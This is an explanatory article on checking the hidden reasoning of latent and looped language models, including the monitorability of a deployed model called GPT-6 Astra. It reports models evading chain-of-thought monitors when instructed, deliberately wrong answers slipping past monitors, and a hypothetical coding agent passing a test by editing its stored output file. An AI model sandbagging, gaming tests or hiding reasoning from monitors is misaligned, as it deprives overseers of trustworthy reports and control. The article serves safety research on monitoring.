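A person checking a written solution confirms that each line takes its inputs from the question or an earlier line, and redoes the calculation. A program can do this if the steps have a fixed form. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, needed correctness labels for the steps Llama 3.1 8B wrote when evaluating expressions such as (3 + 5) × 2. After each step, they prompted the model for the remaining expression, for example 8 × 2, and a program checked whether it had the same value as the original. This check misses errors that leave the value unchanged, so they kept a label only if a larger language model gave the same one. GSM8K word problems contain no expression to evaluate, so for those they used the larger model's labels and reviewed many of them by hand.

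A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a written solution. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or as rewards in training. To produce the training labels, people can mark each step as right or wrong, or developers can have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the correct answer. In the team problem, 9 of 10 continuations might reach 24 after "8 × 2 = 16", but only 1 of 10 after "8 × 2 = 18".

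If the step is a vector, a person can't read it, a rule has no equation to evaluate, and a process reward model that takes text as input can't score it. Labelling by continuation still works to some extent, because researchers can run a continuous-thought model from any latent thought and see whether it answers 24. They would have to add some noise, since Coconut otherwise produces the same next thought every time. But this label only shows whether a thought tends to lead to the right answer, so a thought that leads there by a faulty shortcut scores as well as one that contains a correct step.

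Another option is to translate latent thoughts into a form that existing checkers could use. Chang and colleagues trained a linear map from latent thoughts to the activations at the end of the matching written steps. The mapped thoughts' cosine similarity to those activations was 0.61 higher than that of the unmapped thoughts. However, the activations for "8 × 2 = 16" and "8 × 2 = 18" may be very similar, so a map can achieve high similarity without preserving the difference that a checker needs to detect.

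### Forward chaining

The backtracking search that Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran on Coconut and CODI needs a gold trace, so it can't help with a problem nobody has solved yet. Their other method, forward chaining, builds a trace from the model's own states and tests each step by changing the question:

1. Apply the logit lens to a latent thought and treat the highest-ranked integer as the result of a step.
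2. Collect the numbers the step could have used. These are the numbers in the question, the results found in earlier thoughts, and other high-ranked integers from the previous thought (for CODI, from two thoughts back).
3. List every way to get the result from two or three of these numbers with +, −, × and ÷.
4. Choose one of these candidates and change a number in the question that it depends on. Run the model again and check whether the top integer in the same thought changes to the value the candidate predicts. Make three such attempts, and try the next candidate if too few succeed.
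5. Start from the step that gives the model's final answer and work backwards, adding the steps that supplied its inputs. The trace counts as verified if every step in it does.

In the team problem, if an earlier thought shows 8 and the fifth shows 16, the step could be 8 × 2 or 8 + 8. These candidates make different predictions for some changes to the question:

| Change to the question | 8 × 2 becomes | 8 + 8 becomes |
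|---|---|---|
| 4 new members instead of 5 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Each member recruits 3 people instead of 2 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

The first change can't distinguish between the candidates, but the second can, because only the 8 × 2 candidate would then give 24. Since 24 is also the answer to the original problem, changing the 2 to a 4 would be slightly safer. That candidate would then give 32, which has no other reason to appear.

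Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example from CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. In the problem, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One latent thought showed 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When they gave Ali 23 medals, the thought changed to 18, which fits both calculations. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals, it changed to 16, which fits only 22 − 5. When they changed the 10 to 20, it stayed at 17, although the longer calculation would have given 7. The wrong calculation, 5 + 22 − 10, passed one of the three tests, so the method could have accepted it if one pass had been enough.

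A checker could also locate the error in the run where Izzy had 6 fewer medals. One thought correctly showed 16 for the subtraction, but a later thought showed 40 instead of 38 for the addition, 22 + 16, and the model answered 400 instead of 380.

### How often forward chaining finds a trace

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the method on 460 of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. The rest didn't qualify, mainly because the numbers in each problem had to be single tokens and all different. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they found and verified a trace in 93% of cases if each step had to pass at least one of three tests. This fell to 84% if each step had to pass at least two, and 67% if it had to pass all three.

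The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. One proposed explanation is that the model skips steps on these problems, which may make it more likely to miscalculate.

A verified trace is therefore evidence that the answer is right, but not strong evidence when the model is usually wrong. Suppose the method verifies 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which is close to the largest gap between the two rates. Coconut on GPT-2 gets roughly 33 of every 100 problems right. The method would verify about 30 of those right answers and about 20 of the 67 wrong ones, so only 60% of the verified answers would be right.

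Replacing GPT-2 with the larger Llama model changed the rates by at most 8 points for CODI, but lowered them by as much as 49 points for Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that the larger Coconut model "seems to not show its work nearly as much". It may also do less of its work in the latent thoughts. When they replaced its thoughts with averages over many problems, accuracy fell by 5.8 points, compared with 26 for Coconut on GPT-2. The larger model also settled on its final answer after 22.5% of its latent reasoning on average, compared with 69% for the GPT-2 version. Much of the calculation probably happens while the model reads the question, a stage that forward chaining doesn't cover.

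Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the model may not use the traces they find. Changing a number in the question affects every later state, so a thought can contain the predicted value each time even if the model derives its answer from other states. To test for this, researchers could patch only the thought from the changed run into the original run and check whether the answer changes to match. They should also try forward chaining on a pause-token model, because Aswal and colleagues found readable intermediate results in models without feedback.

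A more basic limit is that changing the question can't distinguish between two methods that always give the same result. In the team problem, the shortcut 8 × 3 always equals 8 × 2 + 8. The 3 is 2 + 1, and the 1 doesn't appear in the question, so forward chaining would return 8 × 2 + 8 even if the model never computed 16.

The method is also hard to use outside arithmetic. It needs a small set of known operations, and it needs results that differ from step to step, whereas every step of a logic puzzle may come out as "true" or "false". It can't test a step that rests entirely on general knowledge, such as the number of legs a spider has, because the question contains nothing to change.

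### Classifiers on attribution graphs

A checker could learn to recognise faulty computation instead of reconstructing each step. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier called CRV on attribution graphs from Llama 3.1 8B. They built a graph for each written step, kept the nodes and arrows responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarised what remained as a list of numbers. These include the number of active features in each layer, their strength, how closely they are connected, and the model's confidence in its next token. The classifier combines many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

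They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | CRV (AUROC, %) | Best other method (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The other methods included measures of the model's confidence and probes on its hidden states.

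Even with a score of 92.5%, the classifier would produce many false alarms, because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also has to flag 37% of the correct ones. If 1 step in 100 is wrong, in 10,000 steps it would catch 95 errors and flag about 3,700 correct steps, so only about 1 flag in 40 would be a real error.

The shape of the graph contributed the least to detecting errors, although the method's name suggests that shape reveals them. AUROC on arithmetic fell only to 90.9% without the measures of how the nodes are connected, compared with 88.3% without the measures of how strong and influential the features are.

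The classifier also transfers poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic expressions, it scored 57.0% on GSM8K, worse than the best simple method, and after training on GSM8K, it scored 45.8% on true-or-false expressions, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together brought it close to the specialised classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K, so it seems to need labelled errors from each kind of task it will check.

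In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct a mistake. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that a feature in the graph can cause an error, but they don't show how often the patterns the classifier relies on cause errors.

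Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking. It also depends on written steps, which the researchers use to determine where each step begins and ends and whether it is correct. A version for latent thoughts would need graphs that trace how each thought feeds into the next, and labels for the hidden steps. Forward chaining might supply some labels for arithmetic, but it would be weakest on wrong answers, where the classifier most needs examples.

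### Reward signals in latent thoughts

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) avoid needing step labels by predicting only whether the final answer will be right. They used the looped model Huginn, which starts each run from random noise, so runs on the same question can give different answers. They collected five runs for each training question and trained a small transformer to predict from the states of all 32 loops whether the answer was correct.

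The resulting classifier, which they call a latent reward model, had an AUROC of 98.7% on the word problems in SVAMP, 88.4% on GSM8K, 80.7% on the programming tasks in MBPP and 67.1% on CommonsenseQA. They then used it to choose between runs. If $r_i$ is the score of run $i$ and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score in the batch, the method accepts the run with probability

$$\phi_i = e^{(r_i - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

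A smaller $\beta$ makes the choice stricter. With $\beta = 0.1$ and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the acceptance probabilities are 100%, 37% and 2%. This selection raised Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K from 32.6% to 38.5%. A majority vote among the answers reached 33.3%. On the other four test sets, the selection added 1.7 to 4.0 points.

The SVAMP result is odd, because a classifier that separates correct runs from incorrect ones almost perfectly improved accuracy by only 2.1 points. It may mostly detect which questions Huginn can answer, which doesn't help to choose between runs on the same question. Or the runs on a question may rarely give different answers, leaving little to choose from. Measuring AUROC separately within each question would show which explanation is right.

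It's also unclear how much of the reasoning was hidden. Lu and colleagues measured 4.9% accuracy for Huginn on GSM8K without written steps, far below the 32.6% here. Du and colleagues also found that classifiers reading only the last ten output tokens worked much better on GSM8K than those reading only the first ten, so the outputs must have been longer than a single number. Huginn apparently wrote out its solutions, and the classifier may partly be detecting mistakes in that text.

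A single score for the whole run can't show where an error occurred. Du and colleagues decoded Huginn's states for (8 − 2) + 2 over 64 loops. The intermediate result, 6, ranked first from loop 32 onward, while the correct answer, 8, never rose above third. For (3 × 2) + 1, which the model got right, 6 ranked first at loops 32 and 48 before 7 replaced it. The decoded tokens show that the first run got the subtraction right but never finished the addition, whereas the classifier would only predict failure for that run and success for the other.

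Labels based on final answers also reward shortcuts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every problem in ProntoQA, one of the logic datasets, can be solved by starting at the named individual and repeatedly moving to the category that belongs to the most other categories. A model that did this would get every answer right without any logical deduction, and a classifier trained on those answers would learn to label the shortcut as valid reasoning.

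The latent reward model transfers better than CRV. A version trained on CommonsenseQA still improved Huginn's arithmetic, perhaps because it had learned a general sign of confidence. If so, it would be useful for choosing between answers but less useful for checking steps, since a model can be confident in a wrong step.

### Training each thought to match a step

All of these methods try to interpret thoughts that were not designed to be checked. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, instead train the thoughts to match written steps. They had noticed that Coconut's training became unstable with more latent thoughts, and that accuracy collapsed to 12.5% with five. The failed model's thoughts were nearly identical to each other and decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no trace of the operations.

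Their remedy is a decoder, a second language model with the same architecture as the first. It receives only the $k$-th latent thought, $z_k$, and has to write the $k$-th step of the gold trace, $s_k$. In the team problem, it would have to write "3 + 5 = 8" from the first thought and "8 × 2 = 16" from the second. The training loss is

$$L = -\lambda_{\text{step}} \sum_k \log p(s_k \mid z_k) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{lm}} \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

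The first term penalises thoughts from which the decoder can't produce the correct step, and the second penalises wrong answers. The two $\lambda$s are weights. Gradients pass through the decoder into the latent thoughts, so the main model learns to put the content of each step into the matching thought.

| Method on GPT-2 | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens or latent thoughts per answer |
|---|---|---|
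| Written steps | 42.7 | 27.6 |
| Coconut | 36.6 | 12.2 |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 44.8 | 12.2 |
| CODI | 42.0 | 12.2 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 12.2 |

So the extra supervision didn't lower accuracy here, and it helped Coconut a lot. The paper gives the gain over CODI on GPT-2 as 4.3 points in its introduction but 0.6 in its results table. Wei and colleagues also report gains over CODI of 3.4, 1.5 and 3.0 points on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. Training remained stable with 8 or 16 latent thoughts.

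The extra work is mostly in training, which needs a second model and a worked solution for every problem. The developers then discard the decoder, so the model answers as fast as before. Anyone who wants to read the steps has to keep the decoder and use it to write them out, which uses up much of the saving in tokens. But the decoder could run after the model has answered, or only on a sample of answers.

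The decoder shows that a thought contains enough information to write the step, but not that the main model uses the thought in the same way. If a thought contains an 8 and an instruction to double it, the decoder could write "8 × 2 = 16" even though the main model goes on to get 18. Researchers could test for this as they would with a natural language autoencoder, by looking at wrong answers and by editing a value to see whether the answer changes to match.

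### Leaving part of the solution in text

A model doesn't have to choose between writing every step and writing none. HybridCoT, which Shannon Shen, Shao and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, interleaves latent thoughts with text. A model of this kind might solve the team problem like this:

question → $h_1$ → 8 → $h_2$ → 16 → $h_3$ → 24

If every number and symbol is one token, the three full equations take 15 tokens, while this version takes three latent thoughts and three tokens. A checker can confirm that 8, 16 and 24 are the right values. If the second number is 18 instead of 16, the error lies between the first and second numbers. The operations remain hidden, so the checker can't distinguish 8 × 2 from 8 + 8 without changing the question. Writing numbers less often would save more time but leave longer stretches to search for an error.

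The model also doesn't have to use the numbers it writes. Unless the design prevents it, $h_3$ can attend directly to $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the model could write 16 and continue with 18. Blocking that attention would force the model to rely on the number it wrote, but would also discard the extra information that latent thoughts are supposed to carry.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the steps readable and saves tokens by changing their form. The model writes a graph of operations, and an ordinary program runs the graph to get the answer. This shortens the output by a factor of up to five or six compared with standard training on written reasoning. Because the program computes the answer, the steps in the graph must be the ones that produced it. But how the model chose those steps is still hidden. If it had already worked out that the answer was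 24, it could write a graph that adds 20 and 4, and the program would return 24.

### When the checker becomes a training target

A checker becomes less reliable once developers use its scores to select outputs or train the model, because both uses favour whatever satisfies the checker.

Selecting the highest-scoring run can by itself favour wrong answers. Suppose a latent reward model gives a top score to 1 in 100 wrong runs, and the reasoning model can't solve the question. One run then has a 1% chance of getting a top score. With 20 runs, the chance that at least one gets a top score is $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$, and with 100 runs it is about 63%. Du and colleagues recognise this problem and keep $\beta$ above zero so that their method doesn't always take the highest-scoring run.

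They also prove a limit on the damage. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, where 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect, the resulting accuracy differs from what a perfect classifier would achieve by at most

$$\sqrt{4\epsilon/\beta}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound on the difference in accuracy is about 1.4, which guarantees nothing because accuracy can't differ by more than 1. With $\beta = 1$ the bound falls to 0.45, but the method then accepts even the worst possible run at least 37% of the time, so it barely selects among runs.

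Training the model against the checker is riskier, because it can produce states the model would never have reached by itself. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning can teach it to cheat without writing down the plan. Latent thoughts may be easier to manipulate than written ones, because gradients can pass directly from the checker into their vectors.

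If a latent thought had two numbers, and the model calculated with the first while the checker read the second, training could turn (18, 18) into (18, 16). The thought would then pass the check with the mistake still in place. Real thoughts have plenty of room for this. Aswal and colleagues found about 127 sensitive directions for Coconut on arithmetic, which leaves hundreds of others that a checker might read and the model might not use.

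SIM-CoT's loss rewards thoughts that its decoder turns into the right step, so a correct decoded step is weaker evidence than it would be from a tool that wasn't used in training. Developers who use SIM-CoT should keep at least one other check, such as forward chaining, out of training and watch whether its results start to diverge from the decoder's.

The table compares the approaches. None of the studies tested whether its checker still works after someone trains a model to satisfy it.

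| Approach | Needs a gold trace? | Tests cause? | Works beyond arithmetic? | Survives training against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | No | Only from the question to the thought | Rarely, since it needs known operations and distinct results | Unknown |
| Classifier on attribution graphs | No, but needs labelled steps | In two repaired examples | Yes, with training for each task | Unknown |
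| Latent reward model | No, only final answers | No | Yes, but weakly on CommonsenseQA | Doubtful, since selection can already exploit its errors |
| SIM-CoT decoder | Yes, in training | No | Only with written solutions to train on | Doubtful, since it is part of the training |
| Text between latent thoughts | Not for checking | Only if later steps must use the text | Yes, where the written parts can be checked | Doubtful, as with other written reasoning |

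For arithmetic, forward chaining followed by patching comes closest to step-wise validation, because it identifies an operation and then tests whether the model uses the result. For other tasks, it is safer to keep some of the steps in text.

### Correct steps toward the wrong goal

All of these methods check whether a model reasons correctly, not what it is trying to do. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that passes a test. It reasons that the test only compares the output with a stored file, that it can edit that file, and that it can therefore pass by editing the file. Every step is correct, but the agent is cheating. Step-wise validation would approve this agent and flag one that made an honest effort but got a calculation wrong.

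A latent reward model could make this worse. If the label for a programming task is whether the code passes its tests, code that passes by cheating gets labelled correct, and the classifier may learn to give it high scores.

There is also no gold trace for misconduct. A researcher can work out that a thought should contain the number 16, but can't list every form a plan to deceive might take. Natural language autoencoders are better suited here, since they can describe a theme, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested, without anyone specifying it in advance.

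Part of forward chaining might still be useful. Researchers could change a fact instead of a number, choosing one that should matter only to a model with a hidden aim, such as whether anyone will review the agent's file edits. If the latent thoughts and the agent's actions change when no one will review the edits, that is a reason to investigate. It wouldn't prove a hidden aim, because an agent might have an innocent reason to work differently without a reviewer, and there is no predicted value to compare the new state with.

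## Evidence from deployed models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models small enough for a university group to train and analyse. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, reportedly also uses loops. Nobody outside the company can see its activations, so outsiders have to rely on a press report, a few public statements and OpenAI's own tests.

### What is known about Astra's design

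On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra loops.

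OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention loops in its section on training. There seem to be no published figures for the number of layers or loops, and OpenAI has not said whether the number of loops can change after training.

Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's depth. A comparison with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be more useful. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. For example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers and Sol had 80, Astra could have 240 layer applications per token, three times as many as Sol, without contradicting Pachocki's statement.

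### Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor

OpenAI tests monitorability by showing a model's chain of thought to a second model, the monitor. The monitor has to detect something the researchers can verify, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer. Its score is the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

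On average, monitors scored lower on Astra's reasoning than on Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty. The gap narrows when OpenAI compares chains of the same length, but that comparison makes Astra seem easier to monitor than it is in real use, where a monitor has only what the model writes. In a few tests, longer reasoning didn't close the gap. On some health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of the change.

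Other tests measure how well a model could hide its reasoning or do without it. The system card includes results from both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a rule about its written reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys a rule about its written reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
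| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning catches, when the model has instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

A rule in the first two rows might be to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. A model that can't follow such rules probably can't disguise its reasoning either, so low scores are reassuring. The third row shows how long humans take on competition problems that the model solves half the time. The UK institute warns that Astra may have seen some of these problems in training, which would inflate its result.

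OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers told the model to misbehave and often to hide it. Astra could evade a monitor in these tests, but that doesn't show it would try to in ordinary use. On OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The first result, that monitors scored lower on Astra's reasoning, came from tests in which nobody told the model to hide anything, so the caveat about adversarial tests doesn't apply to it.

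Monitors that also see the model's actions do much better. In one set of sabotage tests, Astra almost never got past a specialised monitor with access to everything. Seeing the actions helps less when a model underperforms on purpose, probably because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the deliberately wrong multiple-choice answers from either model.

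OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it needs to write down. While working on a programming task, the model had to solve a maths problem that normally takes it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, without revealing this to a monitor. Astra solved some of the problems, but the monitor always noticed. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity, that long enough reasoning has to pass through the text. But this need to write reasoning down gives less protection as the figures in the third row of the table rise, because a model that can solve half-hour problems in one pass can do more reasoning without writing it down.

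OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

### Did looping cause the drop?

The public evidence isn't enough to establish what caused the drop. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability and now works at OpenAI, attributes it to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or training pressure on the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but think greater depth could be a significant part of it.

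A more capable model and a deeper one can each do more before they need to write, so both explanations predict the same thing. The length of the maths problems grew by a factor of 8.6, more than the two- or threefold increase in depth that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But nobody has published how this length should grow with depth, so the difference doesn't rule out looping. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to repeat the tests on a version of Astra with fewer loops and otherwise identical training. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

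### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a rough way to compare such models, since a layer in one design can do more computation than a layer in another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead breaks a network down into operations on at most two numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

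Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, so the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is a circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The definition limits the size of $C$, because an enormous lookup table could otherwise make a deep network look shallow. Opaque serial depth is the same quantity measured between readable points, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, so researchers calculate an upper bound.

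The smallest example in Brown-Cohen and colleagues is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. If the network runs its second hidden layer three times, the total is 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 = 17. An ordinary network with four hidden layers of this size also has a depth of 17.

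For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the residual stream vector and $S$ is the number of tokens in the text. With $d$ = 2,048 and $S$ = 1,024, each layer contributes 44 + 10 + 17 = 71. The four-layer models from the first section then compare as follows.

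| Model | Layer applications without text | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, each run once | 4 | 284 |
| The same, with the middle two layers run three times | 8 | 568 |
| Four layers with six latent thoughts | 28 | 1,988 |

Real models are much deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate depth bounds of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, so the bound grows only 2.6 times while the number of parameters grows 27 times. Sheffield and colleagues find no open model that reasons in writing with a bound above 17,000, but they allow more powerful basic operations, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Scaling ordinary transformers adds depth slowly, whereas 1,000 latent thoughts would multiply depth by about 1,000.

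The table's figure for the looped model assumes that each loop has separate keys and values. In designs where the loops share the final loop's keys and values, late results can return to early layers without passing through text. Each new token in the small looped model could then add about four layer applications to the longest hidden path, from two more loops of two layers each. After 1,000 tokens, the path would be about 4,000 layer applications long instead of 8. It isn't clear from Pachocki's statement whether Astra shares keys and values in this way.

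### What counts as readable text

The measure depends heavily on which points count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates it for Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts a block of text all at once and revises it over many steps. Its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate states count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

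Good interpretability tools could therefore lower a model's opaque depth without changing the model. Sheffield and colleagues rule this out, because they count a point as readable only if it outputs tokens whose meanings come from pretraining on human-understandable data, and only if developers haven't repurposed those tokens to carry another kind of data. This excludes the descriptions a natural language autoencoder produces, because training pushes them to encode the activation. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that interpretability tools can fully replace written reasoning. They predict, but haven't shown, that such tools will work less well on larger models.

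Their rule lets a company calculate the depth before it trains a model, but the rule also counts a garbled chain of thought as readable if ordinary training garbled it. Sheffield and colleagues regard it as a flaw that the measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. A low depth limits how much a model can do without writing, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand what the model writes.

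### Are loops worse than layers?

Astral Codex Ten argues that looping is no more of a concern than ordinary depth, because only the total depth matters. A four-layer model that runs its layers twice gives each token as much processing as an ordinary eight-layer model, which, it argues, nobody would object to. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A 100-layer model has to write parts of the plan down along the way, where a monitor can catch them. Looping the 100 layers ten times removes that safeguard, but so does building a model with 1,000 ordinary layers. The two networks with a depth of 17 illustrate the argument.

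*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Sheffield and colleagues' paper who now works at the evaluation organisation METR. He welcomes OpenAI's openness about depth but points out that Astra could have a "dial", set low for now, that the company could easily turn up. Making an ordinary model deeper requires new layers and a lot of training. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has raised the related concern that OpenAI may have started a race towards models with more and more loops. Kahn found that several other safety experts shared this worry and were more troubled by the precedent than by Astra itself.

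Both sides agree that loops and layers are equally opaque at the same depth. They disagree only about how long the depth will stay low. That depends on whether extra loops help, and the research models give mixed evidence. Huginn can run 64 loops, though it rarely ran that many in training, and its GSM8k score stopped improving by 32. Of Blayney and colleagues' small models, only the stable ones kept performing well when run for more loops than in training. An adjustable loop count is therefore most useful to a developer who has trained the model to run many loops.

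Computing power also limits the number of loops. Whatever is used for loops can't be used to write more tokens, and Astral Codex Ten suggests this is why OpenAI would stop at a few. That balance could change if developers learn to train loops more effectively. The concern about a dial is a good reason for companies to disclose the greatest depth at which a model still works well and the depth they currently use. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that both figures would be informative.

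### No public study of a deployed looped model

As of November 2026, no interpretability study of a deployed looped model seems to be public. Blayney and colleagues studied loops in research models. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, which is deployed but not known to use loops.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have announced a policy on looped models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, write that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep reasoning readable, but that is the view of three researchers, not a company commitment. Google DeepMind has also released DiffusionGemma, which Sheffield and colleagues count as having high opaque depth. Sheffield and colleagues are also somewhat concerned about Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because some of its layers carry a hidden state from token to token, which they estimate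 increases its opaque depth moderately.

### Probes that already run in products

OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to reading the chain of thought that it is investigating. Google DeepMind and Anthropic already use a simple form of it in their products, a probe that looks for one kind of misuse. For an activation $h$, a linear probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

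where training on labelled examples sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$, and $p$ is the estimated probability of misuse. The main model has already computed $h$, so the probe adds very little work. With 2,048 numbers in the vector, it needs about 4,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 2 billion for a separate classifier with 1 billion parameters.

In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and said the work had informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The main difficulty was unfamiliar inputs. In particular, probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over all tokens and flags an input if the average is above zero. If 20 suspicious tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt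 but −0.99 in a 10,000-token document. Using the highest token score instead would catch both inputs, but longer documents would have more chances to trigger a false alarm.

Some probe designs coped better with long inputs, but they also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Combining the probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best balance of accuracy and cost.

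Anthropic described a similar combination in the same month, for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. The system combines probes on Claude's activations with separate classifiers. A first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more computing power. Anthropic reported that the system used a fortieth as much computing power as its baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

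A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, and most of them could be mistakes if harmful requests are even rarer. That is tolerable for a filter that blocks an answer, but it would be a lot of work for people who had to investigate every flag.

These systems work because their developers know what they are looking for and can collect examples of it. A probe measures an activation along only one direction. With $w$ = (1, 0) and $b$ = 0, the activations (3, 5) and (3, −7) get the same score, even if the reasoning behind them is different. A probe that finds a 16 in the team problem can't show which step produced it or whether the model used it, and neither can a lens. A probe for cyberattacks could also miss a coding agent that plans to edit the file its test reads, because the probe wasn't trained on examples of that.

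Adding more probes gives a longer list of things present in each activation, but doesn't show how one led to another. In a looped model, developers would also have to decide which loop to probe. A probe trained on the state after the second loop might fail if the developers later raised the number of loops to four, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of this.
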